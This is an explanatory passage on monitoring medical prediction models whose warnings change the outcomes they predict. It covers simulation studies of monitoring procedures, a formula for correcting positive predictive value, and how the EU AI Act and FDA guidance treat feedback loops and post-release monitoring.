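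Heavy reliance on the score can also leave too few untreated patients to monitor. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 percent. This greatly delayed detection of a change that mainly affected high-risk patients, but had little effect when the change was equally large among low-risk patients.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared six procedures for monitoring a model that predicts whether discharged patients will return within 30 days. Each procedure paired one of three performance measures with either ordinary records or records from patients who received follow-up appointments at random. In the simulations, risk rose suddenly after the first 500 patients. The team also tested a naive procedure that ignored the effect of treatment.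 It detected the change fastest when the change affected everyone, partly because the release itself had already lowered the model's positive predictive value, but it was one of the slowest in some other settings.

The most powerful of the corrected procedures checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients. It worked about as well with ordinary records as with randomised ones, which is encouraging for hospitals that can't randomise treatment, but with ordinary records it still depends on conditional exchangeability. Feng and colleagues also list problems that the simulations left out. For example, emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient because of an earlier high-risk prediction. The prediction then influences the recorded outcome even if it doesn't affect the patient's health.

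These procedures raise an alarm when performance changes, but they don't estimate how accurate the model now is. Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that does. They first estimate how much the model's release has changed the overall event rate:

E = (effect of treatment × share treated after release) − (effect of treatment × share treated before release)

The two treatment effects can differ, because doctors may treat different patients after release. The corrected positive predictive value is then

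corrected value = observed value − E/(share of patients flagged)

Suppose doctors treat all 200 flagged patients, nobody received this treatment before release, and it lowers the risk by 20 percentage points. Then E is −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04, or 40 fewer arrests per thousand patients. The observed predictive value is 20 percent. Subtracting −0.04/0.2 raises it by 20 points to 40 percent, the value before release. A similar formula raises the sensitivity from 50 percent back to 67. E also estimates the strength of the loop.

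Ansari and colleagues tested the correction on a million simulated patients in four scenarios. In one, a new laboratory test prompted additional treatment at the same time as the model. The corrected sensitivity and predictive value were close to the true values in all four scenarios, while the uncorrected ones were far off. There is no comparable test on real patients.

The correction depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect. If analysts think treatment lowers the risk by 25 percentage points when it actually lowers it by 20, they get a predictive value of 45 percent instead of 40. Unrecorded reasons for treatment could easily cause such an error, and Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that no test can rule them out. In their simulations, clinicians ignored information that only they had, so the good results don't show how the method would perform when clinicians use it. The error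 would be small if the model changed which patients got treatment but not how many, as in an intensive care unit that is always full, and if the treatment estimate was equally wrong before and after release. The method also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes and to models that make a single prediction per patient and influence care only through their warnings.

Another approach uses a substitute for the missing outcome. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system by Coombs and colleagues in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, and staff inspect cases where these disagree with the predictions of a model that reads scans. Later treatment can't change what was visible on the scan, so this avoids the problem for existing conditions, but it can't show whether a treated patient would otherwise have had a heart attack. The extracted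 diagnoses may also be wrong, and a radiologist who saw the model's prediction before writing the report may have repeated its mistake.

### What regulators require

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops, but only in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any such loops. This wording describes only input feedback. The requirement doesn't cover a frozen hospital score, even if the score's warnings change the outcomes it predicts. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a score that its provider refits once a year.

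Other provisions do apply to frozen high-risk models. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training data for possible biases, especially where outputs influence inputs for future operations. Article 15(4) requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a released system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, which would cover a case like the Google classifier if the systems involved were high-risk. Article 72 doesn't require them to run an experiment or to separate model-caused drift from ordinary drift.

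The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a loan that defaults after three years. For most systems, the Act doesn't explicitly require the logs to include what people did in response to a prediction.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported that month. The requirements for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027. The requirements for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover apply from 2 August 2028. Systems released before the relevant date are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a model that stays frozen could avoid the requirements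 for years.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical prediction models as devices. Its guidance isn't binding, but the draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends that manufacturers plan how to detect changes in performance after release and investigate the causes. Final guidance from December 2024 covers *predetermined change control plans*, which let a manufacturer get approval in advance for specified changes, such as retraining on new data. A manufacturer could use such a plan to state how it will handle records that the device has influenced.

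Manufacturers have a binding duty to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. Reporting works best when a failure is obvious. A self-fulfilling prediction of death looks correct, so nobody has much reason to report it.
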